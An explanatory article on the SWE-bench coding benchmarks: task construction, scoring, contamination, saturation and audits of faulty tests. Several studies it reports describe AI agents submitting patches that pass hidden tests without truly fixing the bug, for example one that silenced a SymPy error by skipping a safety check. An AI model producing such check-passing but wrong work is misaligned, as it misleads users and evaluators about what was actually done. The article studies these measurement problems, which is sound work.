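# SWE-bench and agentic coding benchmarks: what the scores measure and how contamination affects them

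## How a SWE-bench task is built, run and scored

SWE-bench is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled its 2,294 tasks from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer has already fixed. The AI system receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. A task counts as solved if the system's fix passes tests that the system never sees, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

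Developers routinely report that percentage when they release a model, often in a system card, which describes the model's capability and safety evaluations. The score also informs safety work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. Most scores that developers publish today are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand.

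The rest of this section uses some common programming terms. A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and a record of every past change. Each recorded change is a commit. An issue is a ticket in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. A patch is a file that lists the lines of code to delete and add. A pull request is a contributor's proposal to change the project, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and checks the result.

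### From pull request to task

A programmer who fixes a bug in a well-run project usually also adds a test that would catch the bug if it came back. SWE-bench uses the bug report as the question, the programmer's code as a reference answer, and the new test to mark other answers automatically.

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects on GitHub. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved at least one issue, and that changed the project's test files. For each of these candidates, they installed the project as it was before the pull request, added only the new tests, and ran them. Then they added the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate if everything installed and ran, and if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed candidates whose first run crashed with the kinds of error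 that a missing name produces, because no solver can guess the name the original programmer gave a new function. This left the 2,294 tasks.

A finished task has four parts. The first identifies the base commit, the state of the repository just before the pull request. The second is the problem statement, which is the title and text of the issue. The other two come from splitting the pull request. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the test patch, which stays hidden from the solver. All other changes become the gold patch, the human-written fix used as the reference solution.

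In a typical task, finding the code to change is as much a part of the problem as writing the fix. Issues average 195 words. The repositories average 438,000 lines of non-test code across about 3,000 files, and the gold patch changes an average of 33 of those lines. More than half of the 2,294 tasks come from two projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 850, and the algebra library SymPy supplies 386.

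### One task from start to finish

The task django__django-11099 is among the easiest in the collection and short enough to show in full. Django has two validators that check whether a new username contains only permitted characters. Grosse reported to the project, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that both accepted names ending in a line break.

The cause was the `$` symbol in a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. Both validators used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` marks the start of the text, the square brackets list the permitted characters, the plus sign after them means "one or more of these", and `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so the validators accepted "joe" followed by an invisible newline. The ticket included this explanation, the module to change, and a replacement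 pattern, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, in which `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. Django's maintainers tagged the ticket as "easy pickings".

An AI system that attempts the task gets this text and the old code. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarizes how two agents (language models that can use tools and act in several steps) attempted it. One agent first looked for the validators in a folder that did not exist, then found the right file and changed the pattern in both places. It wrote two scripts to check its work, but both failed because they lacked Django's settings. A third script, which tested only the patterns, confirmed that they now rejected a trailing newline. The agent submitted without running Django's own tests and left its three scripts in the repository. The other agent compared the old and new patterns on sample usernames,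 made the same edit, ran all 494 existing tests for Django's login code, and left no extra files.

The human fix is smaller than the one Grosse proposed. As printed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the gold patch makes this change once in each validator:

```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The opening `^` stayed because a contributor to the ticket worked out that `^` and `\A` behave identically with the settings Django uses here. Both agents followed the ticket and wrote `\A`, so their patches differ from the gold patch as text but accept and reject exactly the same usernames. SWE-bench only runs the submitted code and never compares it with the gold patch, so a solver can fix the problem in a way the original programmer did not think of.

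Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the relevant test file from a later Django release, contains an example of such a check. One test gives the Unicode validator a list of invalid usernames, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, and passes only if the validator rejects all of them. Another test does the same for the ASCII validator. Both tests fail with the old pattern, which accepts the trailing line break, and pass with the new one. Tests that change in this way are called fail-to-pass tests, and SWE-bench uses them to check whether a submission fixed the reported problem.

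The same file also contains tests unrelated to the bug. One checks that Django rejects "godzilla" as too common a password, and another that it rejects a password made only of digits. Such tests are called pass-to-pass because they pass before the fix and should still pass after it. They catch submissions that fix the bug but break something else. SWE-bench runs every test in the files that the test patch changes, so even a tiny fix is usually checked against a fair number of pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 per task.

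### The scoring rule

To mark a submission, the evaluation software resets the repository to the base commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the solver's patch and runs the tests. Write $F_i$ for the fail-to-pass tests of task $i$ and $P_i$ for its pass-to-pass tests. The result for the task is

$$
r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch applies and every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
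$$

and the resolved rate over a benchmark of $N$ tasks is the mean,

$$
R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .
$$

A test missing from the output counts as a failure. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the software tries once to repair its formatting. If the patch still does not apply, the attempt scores zero.

There is no partial credit. An agent that corrected the ASCII validator but forgot the Unicode one would score nothing on the Django task, however good its diagnosis. Tasks also count equally regardless of difficulty, so on the 500 tasks of Verified, swapping one symbol and restructuring several files each add 0.2 percentage points. The score does not measure anything the tests do not exercise. Jimenez and colleagues caution that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, since they found that model-written fixes could be less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

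Scores are usually reported as Pass@1, the share of tasks solved with a single attempt at each. Agents can behave differently each time, so one run gives only an estimate of the agent's underlying success rate. Johnson and Helm therefore define a system's score as an expected value over its possible runs, which a developer can approximate by running the whole benchmark several times and averaging the results.

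### What makes the test agentic

Older coding benchmarks, such as HumanEval from 2021, mostly pose self-contained problems that a model can solve by reading a description and writing a function of a few lines. For a SWE-bench task, the model needs more than the description, which seldom contains the code to be changed, and the whole repository is usually too long to paste into a prompt.

In the first experiments, the model still wrote its answer in one go, much as in the older format. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick out files that looked relevant, put them in the prompt, and asked for a patch. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Poor search was part of the problem. With room for 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the search missed every file edited by the gold patch in almost half of the tasks. Even when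 the researchers supplied exactly the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%, and it had no way to run the code or learn that a patch was wrong.

Agents work in a loop. The model takes one action, such as searching for a word, opening a file, editing a line or running a test, and sees the result before it chooses the next. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple version that the research organisation uses for its own measurements. The model gets the issue text, a command line and two tools for editing files, and after each turn it sees how many tokens it has left. It can reproduce the bug, try a fix, run the existing tests and try again if they fail. It cannot run the hidden tests, which are added to the repository only after it has finished.

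All of this happens inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the operating system files, the project and the other software the project needs. The container lets evaluators start every attempt from the same state and confines the agent's actions. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the project's history from after the issue, where the agent could otherwise read the human solution.

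A scaffold is the software that supplies a model's tools, instructions and limits. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent, and SWE-bench always scores the combination. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which a designer fixes the sequence of steps in advance (find the faulty code, repair it, check the repair) from those in which the model decides what to do next, and note that many of the best systems mix the two. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper subset of 300 tasks, with an early search-and-paste scaffold and 28.3% with a later, more elaborate one.

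### From 2 percent to 95 percent

By August 2024 the best agents resolved about 20% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI had begun to suspect that some of the remaining tasks were impossible. In one of its examples, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the person who filed the issue points out that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether something is wrong. The hidden test passes only if the function gives a deprecation warning in wording that the developers chose in a discussion the solver never sees, so even an excellent programmer would fail.

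This mattered to OpenAI because impossible tasks make a benchmark understate what a model can do, and an underestimate is the dangerous error when the score informs a judgement of risk. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue text was underspecified and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure or flagged another major problem.

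The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and many had both faults. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left roughly 540. It kept as many of the hardest as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, still consists mostly of short tasks. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 fixes and more than an hour for only 45.

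OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified with the best scaffold tested, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Some of that increase may reflect easier tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest bands, as one would expect if the review had removed broken tasks and not just hard ones. Later audits found that some broken tasks remained.

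Scores on Verified then rose quickly. In the leaderboard records that Johnson and Helm reproduce, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.0% in October 2024, one built on Claude 4 Opus scored 73.2% in May 2025, and one built on Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.2% in December 2025. Progress seemed to stall around 80% for a few months. Then, in June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which R&D World (2026) lists at 95.5% and 95.0%, based on the company's system card. These figures don't measure the models alone, because the scaffolds also changed and the 2% from 2023 is a score on the full benchmark.

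Other benchmarks extend the original method beyond Python and text. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, including Java, Go and Rust. SWE-bench Multimodal, which the SWE-bench website lists at 480 tasks, uses issues that include visual elements such as screenshots. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, uses the same method with harder tasks.

### Contamination and saturation

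SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to two problems that can make a benchmark score meaningless. One is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks, their solutions or close derivatives in a model's training data. A contaminated model may solve a task partly because the answer was in that data.

SWE-bench is exposed to contamination because every issue and fix was public before it became a task. The fixes also remain in the projects' code. For example, Django's current source code contains the corrected username pattern in both validators. In the post that introduced Verified, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting Verified scores, citing contamination and faulty tests, after an investigation in which one model reproduced the fix to this Django task from memory.

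Jimenez and colleagues foresaw this problem and pointed out that anyone could rerun their procedure on newer pull requests to get tasks that postdate a model's training. They also compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, given the right files, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. This was mildly reassuring in 2023, but we can infer little from it about models that solve nearly all the tasks and were trained on far more recent data. Verified is also a fixed list, so no newer tasks are added to it.

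A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. One way to tell how close a benchmark is to saturation is to count the tasks that at least one agent has solved. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton University, includes this count. Another way is to convert differences in percentage scores into numbers of tasks. The half-point difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, is two or three bug fixes out of 500.

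## What fixing these issues shows about programming ability

Suppose that every hidden test in SWE-bench Verified were sound and that no model had seen any of the tasks in training. A score of 95% would then support the claim that, given a clear written report of a fault in a well-tested Python project, the agent can usually find and repair the code responsible in one attempt, without help and without breaking what the neighbouring tests check. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) similarly wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own.

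Readers often want to infer more, for example that the agent could do a software engineer's job or that a project could use 95% of its patches unchanged. Whether those inferences are justified depends on what the tasks ask for, where the tasks come from, and how much passing the tests proves.

### What an agent has to do

Unlike the username bug in the previous section, many tasks don't come with a diagnosis. In sympy-22714, a SymPy user switched off automatic evaluation, created a two-dimensional point, and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, trace the cause to the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returns something that Python treats as true whatever the number is, so the check for imaginary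 coordinates always raises the error. The human fix changes one line, but a programmer has to read the definitions of two other functions to see why it works.

The agent must also avoid breaking code that already works. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that failed a Django task until they gave it a tool that picks out the relevant old tests. With the tool, its first patch broke an existing test about empty directories, but the agent read the failure message, revised the patch and solved the task. Choosing the relevant tests is difficult because the projects behind Verified have almost 11,800 tests on average, and a full run typically takes more than 20 minutes.

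The agent never has to notice that something is wrong. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that matters. The researchers collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 repositories, gave agents a version of each repository that contained many of its bugs, and asked them to fix as many as they could find. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. The researchers then tested hints on a subset of 20 repositories. The same model fixed 11.0% of the bugs when given the names of the files to change, 19.2% when also given the exact lines, and 75.3% when given the original issue reports.

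A description of the wrong behaviour therefore helped far more than the location of the faulty code, and SWE-bench always supplies the description. The 4.7% figure somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because agents had to handle all of a repository's bugs in one run and got no credit for fixing real bugs that the maintainers had never recorded. When the researchers supplied the line numbers and allowed a separate run for each bug, the model's score doubled to 39.2%. Even so, an agent that fixes nearly every reported bug may still be poor at maintaining a codebase when nobody reports the bugs.

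Engineers also decide what to build, design it, clarify vague requests, review colleagues' code and maintain projects for years. SWE-bench Verified doesn't directly test any of these skills. Its reviewers removed unclear issues, the agent can't ask anyone questions, and nobody has to maintain the patch afterwards.

Newer benchmarks cover some of the missing work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) has 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or refactor, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the company's own Codex scaffold, passed 43.5%. Every model compared on the refactoring tasks would have passed 60–80% of them if graded by tests alone. A language model also graded each patch against a checklist written by engineers, and pass rates on the checklist were roughly 15 to 40 percentage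 points lower. Agents often left obsolete definitions and unused imports behind, or did only part of the restructuring.

Larger changes are harder too. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked engineers to write 100 new change requests for codebases they knew well, in 11 languages. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of the model that scored 95.0% on Verified, got 46.5%. These figures include partial credit, and the researchers chose tasks because they were hard for current models, so the gap doesn't measure how much Verified overstates a model's ability. The results do show that a near-perfect score on small repairs doesn't rule out frequent failure on larger changes.

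### What the 500 tasks contain

The table breaks down the time estimates of OpenAI's reviewers and adds the average patch sizes that Brand and Denain report.

| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported |

These times are guesses. OpenAI asked reviewers how long a developer who could work out the solution would need to decide on it and write it. The reviewers had time to familiarize themselves with each codebase but were not necessarily experts in it. Their guesses may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. Four tasks are too few to show whether the guesses are generally too low, but the order of the time bands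 looks sound because the patches grow steadily from one band to the next.

The benchmark has few long tasks, so a score can show only a limited amount about longer work. An agent that failed all 45 of the tasks estimated to take over an hour could still score 91%. An agent that scores 95% must have solved at least 20 of those 45, which is some evidence about how it would do on jobs of a few hours. It is almost no evidence about jobs of a day or more, because the three longest tasks together account for only 0.6 percentage points of the score.

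The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classifies 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. They attribute this to how SWE-bench selects tasks. A pull request that closes an issue and comes with its own tests tends to be a small, isolated repair, and the human review then removed issues without a clear scope. OpenAI estimated that 77.8% of the tasks in the original benchmark would take less than an hour. The share in Verified is 91%.

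Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn together supply over 80%, while the five smallest projects supply about 8%. The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on one web framework and a few scientific and documentation tools. An agent could do badly on all five of the smallest projects and lose at most about 8 percentage points.

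Brand and Denain argue that this mix makes it hard to generalize. All of the tasks are in Python, so the score contains no direct evidence about other languages. The projects are also popular and public, so models have probably encountered their structure and conventions in training, whereas most engineers work on private code that no outside model was trained on. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so the code makes little use of newer Python features. Agents might still do well on a bank's Java code, for example, but someone would have to test them on it to find out.

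### Whether a passing patch is good enough to merge

A maintainer who reviews a pull request looks beyond the tests, checking that the code works in untested cases, leaves unrelated features alone and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how often patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would also pass this kind of review.

METR paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues in Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They saw every patch as a GitHub pull request, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

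The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Across the five models, the adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points below without the adjustment.

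Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke different code or did not fix the reported problem. The newer Claude models mostly did better. Claude 4 Opus passed hardly more reviews than its predecessor, but many more of its failures were for code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality. To check whether maintainers were rejecting good work over minor flaws, METR also counted as passing every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their test scores.

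METR cautions that better instructions might remove many of the complaints about quality, and that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. That difference makes the comparison with human patches uneven, and a maintainer might also have recognized a patch that was already part of the project. Other choices favoured the AI patches, since METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the reviewers to overlook missing tests. The sample covers three of the 12 projects and leaves out Django, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how many patches maintainers would accept from a model that scores 95%. It does show that a resolved rate is a poor estimate of the share of issues an agent can close unaided.

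Other researchers have looked for patches that pass the tests but behave wrongly. In the SymPy task, for example, an agent called CodeStory stopped the false error by making SymPy skip the safety check whenever evaluation was off. The hidden tests passed, but SymPy would now accept a point with imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues used a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which the AI patch and the human patch give different results. They applied it to the passing patches of three agents and found a difference in 29.6% of them. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, and they judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. They also ran each project's full set of tests, most of which SWE-bench leaves out, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They estimate that the two problems together inflated the agents' scores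 by 6.2 percentage points.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, based on stronger tests. The researchers had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about one in five) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents and cut the leading score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only the main case.

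Reviewers could disagree about how many of these patches should fail. One Django task asks for a change in how Django passes a password to a database program. The human patch first converts the password to text, but 25 AI patches omit that step, so they fail if someone has set a number as the password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the patches could be considered either wrong or just less robust. The researchers also had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the human solution.

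Reviewers sometimes add their own requirements, and agents can miss these even when given them in writing. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real code reviews, such as that an error message must name the unsupported data type. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of those broke the stated requirement.

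The estimates range from about a tenth of passing patches to a half because the studies apply different standards. Wang and colleagues counted only clear errors, while METR's maintainers could reject working code they did not want in their project. The lower estimates are more useful for judging whether an agent understood a bug, and METR's is more useful to a manager who wants to know how much review the agent's work will need.

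### Why the score is informative all the same

One argument for SWE-bench is that it leaves little to opinion. The problems and their fixes come from real projects, and anyone can rerun the tests to see whether a solution passes, without asking a human or a language model to judge it.

The tasks that the top agents fail also tend to have longer time estimates from the reviewers than the tasks they solve. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 agents' results on Verified, task by task. All of the top ten agents solved the same 285 tasks, and the reviewers had put 49% of those in the shortest time band and none in the longest. None of the ten solved another 51 tasks, of which only 14% were in the shortest band and 33% were estimated at over an hour. The reviewers made their estimates before any of those agents existed, so the results could not have influenced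 the estimates.

Stronger agents also tend to solve the tasks that weaker ones solve, plus others. Among the leading agents, the higher-scoring one of a pair typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the other had solved, compared with 77.4% if their successes had been unrelated. We would not expect so much overlap if scores were mostly luck or reflected a different trick for each agent. The order also mostly held after Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests. The new ranking of the top 30 had a correlation of 0.82 with the old one, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, although the agent in first place dropped to fifth.

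Scores on Verified also seem to correlate with scores on tests unrelated to GitHub issues. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a single underlying factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores across a wide set of tests. Verified has a weight of 0.23 in that factor, not far below the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

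Epoch AI warns that correlations like these can rest on as few as five models, and that models released years apart will fall in the same order on almost any test. The agreement is good evidence that Verified can distinguish a 2023 model from a 2025 one, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish two models released in the same month. In the data of Liu and colleagues, which end in 2025 with a top score of 79.2%, chance could explain the difference between any two neighbouring agents in the top 30.

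The ranking of recent models can reverse from one coding benchmark to another. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, lists Claude Opus 5 at 92.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 80.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests longer work at a command line, Kimi K3 scores 88.3% and Claude Opus 5 scores 77.3%. The report uses each model's highest published score, so differences in scaffolds may explain part of the reversal.

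How well a high score on Verified predicts skills it doesn't test depends on why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI gives two possible explanations. One is that a single general ability improves performance everywhere, in which case a model that repairs Django well should also be better at design or refactoring. The other is that developers are training many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Scores would still rise together, but a skill that nobody had trained could lag far behind. The analysis finds slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller statistical factor on which several Claude models score high. These models do well at tasks that require using tools and acting in steps, and less well at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

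## Checking whether the tests and task descriptions are sound

A hidden test can reject a correct fix, which makes the score too low, or accept an incorrect one, which makes it too high. SWE-bench is prone to both mistakes because programmers wrote its tests to confirm the change in their own pull request, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI removed tasks with unfair tests when it made SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but later audits found many faults among the 500 tasks that remained.

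### What can be wrong with a task

Hiding the tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026) states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a task asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, an evaluator may test the program on a JSON file the agent has never seen. If the task asks for JSON and CSV support, testing a third format adds a requirement.

The task pylint-4551 breaks this rule. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, and gave an example of the label the diagram should show. The programmer who fixed the problem put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. These tests are overly strict because they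 require an unstated detail of the implementation. As OpenAI explained in its February 2026 audit of Verified, many valid solutions fail because Python can't find the function and so can't load the test file. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks that depend on new names, but they missed this one.

Wide tests check for functions that the description doesn't request. In sympy-18199, a user reports a bug in `nthroot_mod`, which finds the whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

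$$
x^n \equiv a \pmod p,
$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, and the function left it out. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues with the same function and made it work when $p$ is not a prime number. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only the one about zero. OpenAI found that models often added the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

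Low-coverage tests have the opposite fault and let incomplete fixes pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn. To resolve the issue, a function that fits curves to pairs of x and y values must handle missing data. The hidden test covers only the case where both x and y have gaps. An IBM agent's patch passed this test, but it deleted the gaps from x and y separately. If only x had a gap, the two lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

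A description can also mislead the solver towards behaviour that the tests reject. OpenAI added this fault to its list in a later audit, where it also renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts". Both names describe the same mismatch, which can be seen as a fault in the tests or in the description.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) rates tests on a scale of strictness. The best rating goes to tests that check what the issue describes almost word for word, and the next to tests that add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error. Lower ratings go to tests that accept only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message, and then to tests that check how the programmer wrote the fix, such as a private method or a new name. Nearly every test checks something that the issue doesn't spell out, so auditors have to decide before they start where on such a scale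 a task becomes unfair.

### How to audit a task

Auditors who want to estimate how common faults are need a random sample of tasks, such as the 1,699 that OpenAI reviewed in 2024. If they instead want to find as many unfair tests as possible for a given amount of work, they should start with the tasks that strong agents keep failing.

The auditor then reads the issue and the old code and works out what a fix has to do, without looking at the gold patch. Someone who already knows the name `get_annotation` may well find it obvious. The language-model judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* get only what an agent would see, plus the tests, so that the gold patch can't bias their assessment.

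The auditor next compares the tests with the description, checking whether the issue, the existing code or common practice gives a solver reason to expect each assertion. Software can do part of this work. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that lists every name, file path and fixed value a test depends on and classifies whether the solver could have known it. On held-out examples, 89.2% of its flags were right and it found 92.9% of the real cases. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of linked programming tasks, Ding used the program to find that 25 of the 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or path the solver could neither read nor infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one.

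Reading the tasks misses some faults, so auditors should also examine agents' attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, used both methods on its 731 public tasks. First, a language model compared each description with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed the model's flags. This picked out 161 tasks. Four combinations of model and scaffold then attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that reading had missed. Studying failures alone would have missed 146 of the 200 tasks flagged in total. Auditors should inspect successful attempts too, because studying failures won't reveal low-coverage tests.

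The best evidence that a test is too strict is a correct fix that it rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required this evidence in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. Two coding agents, one built on Claude and one on GPT, looked for assertions that might reject a correct patch, then had to write such a patch and run the tests on it. For 374 tasks, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure, the agents examined each other's patches and debated whether the tests were too strict. They cleared 171 of these tasks after debate, which suggests that auditors who rely on a first impression will wrongly reject a fair number of sound tasks. The audit still found overly strict tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and both agents confirmed 963 of those.

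Several engineers should label each task independently, since one person can easily miss a problem or imagine one. They also need training. For the 2024 review, OpenAI first labelled 50 tasks carefully and admitted only developers who passed a test based on those tasks.

The rule for combining labels matters as much as the number of labels. In 2024 a single severe rating from any of three reviewers was enough to remove a task, a policy that OpenAI itself called "overzealous". Suppose that each reviewer wrongly condemns a sound task with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ reviewers does so is

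$$
1-(1-q)^k .
$$

With $q = 0.1$, that is 27% for three reviewers and 47% for six. A strict veto is reasonable when there are plenty of spare tasks and the aim is a clean set, but it is a poor way to estimate how many tasks are faulty. For that estimate, auditors should discuss disagreements or pass them to a second team.

The last step is to publish the label for each task with the reason for it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the findings or rescore old results. This limited *One to More, More to One* (2026), which set out to drop the broken tasks from Pro but removed a task only if someone had released evidence about that particular task. Of the 113 tasks it removed, just one was excluded because of OpenAI's audit.

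### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on Verified and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Overly strict tests affected about 49 tasks (35.5%), wide tests about 26 (18.8%), and other faults about 7 (5.1%).

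All 82 of those tasks had passed the 2024 review. One likely reason is that the 2024 reviewers had to imagine which valid solutions a test might reject. The 2026 auditors could instead start from tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

OpenAI audited the public part of Pro in July 2026, according to Ganhotra. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the procedure. An automated filter analyzed the description, tests and model attempts for each of the 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

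In one review, AI agents worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests and study the neighbouring code. This helped them tell real gaps in the description from ambiguities that a solver could resolve by following the project's conventions. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken.

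In the other review, five trained software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis, and they referred disagreements for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. When the agents had assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of Pro.

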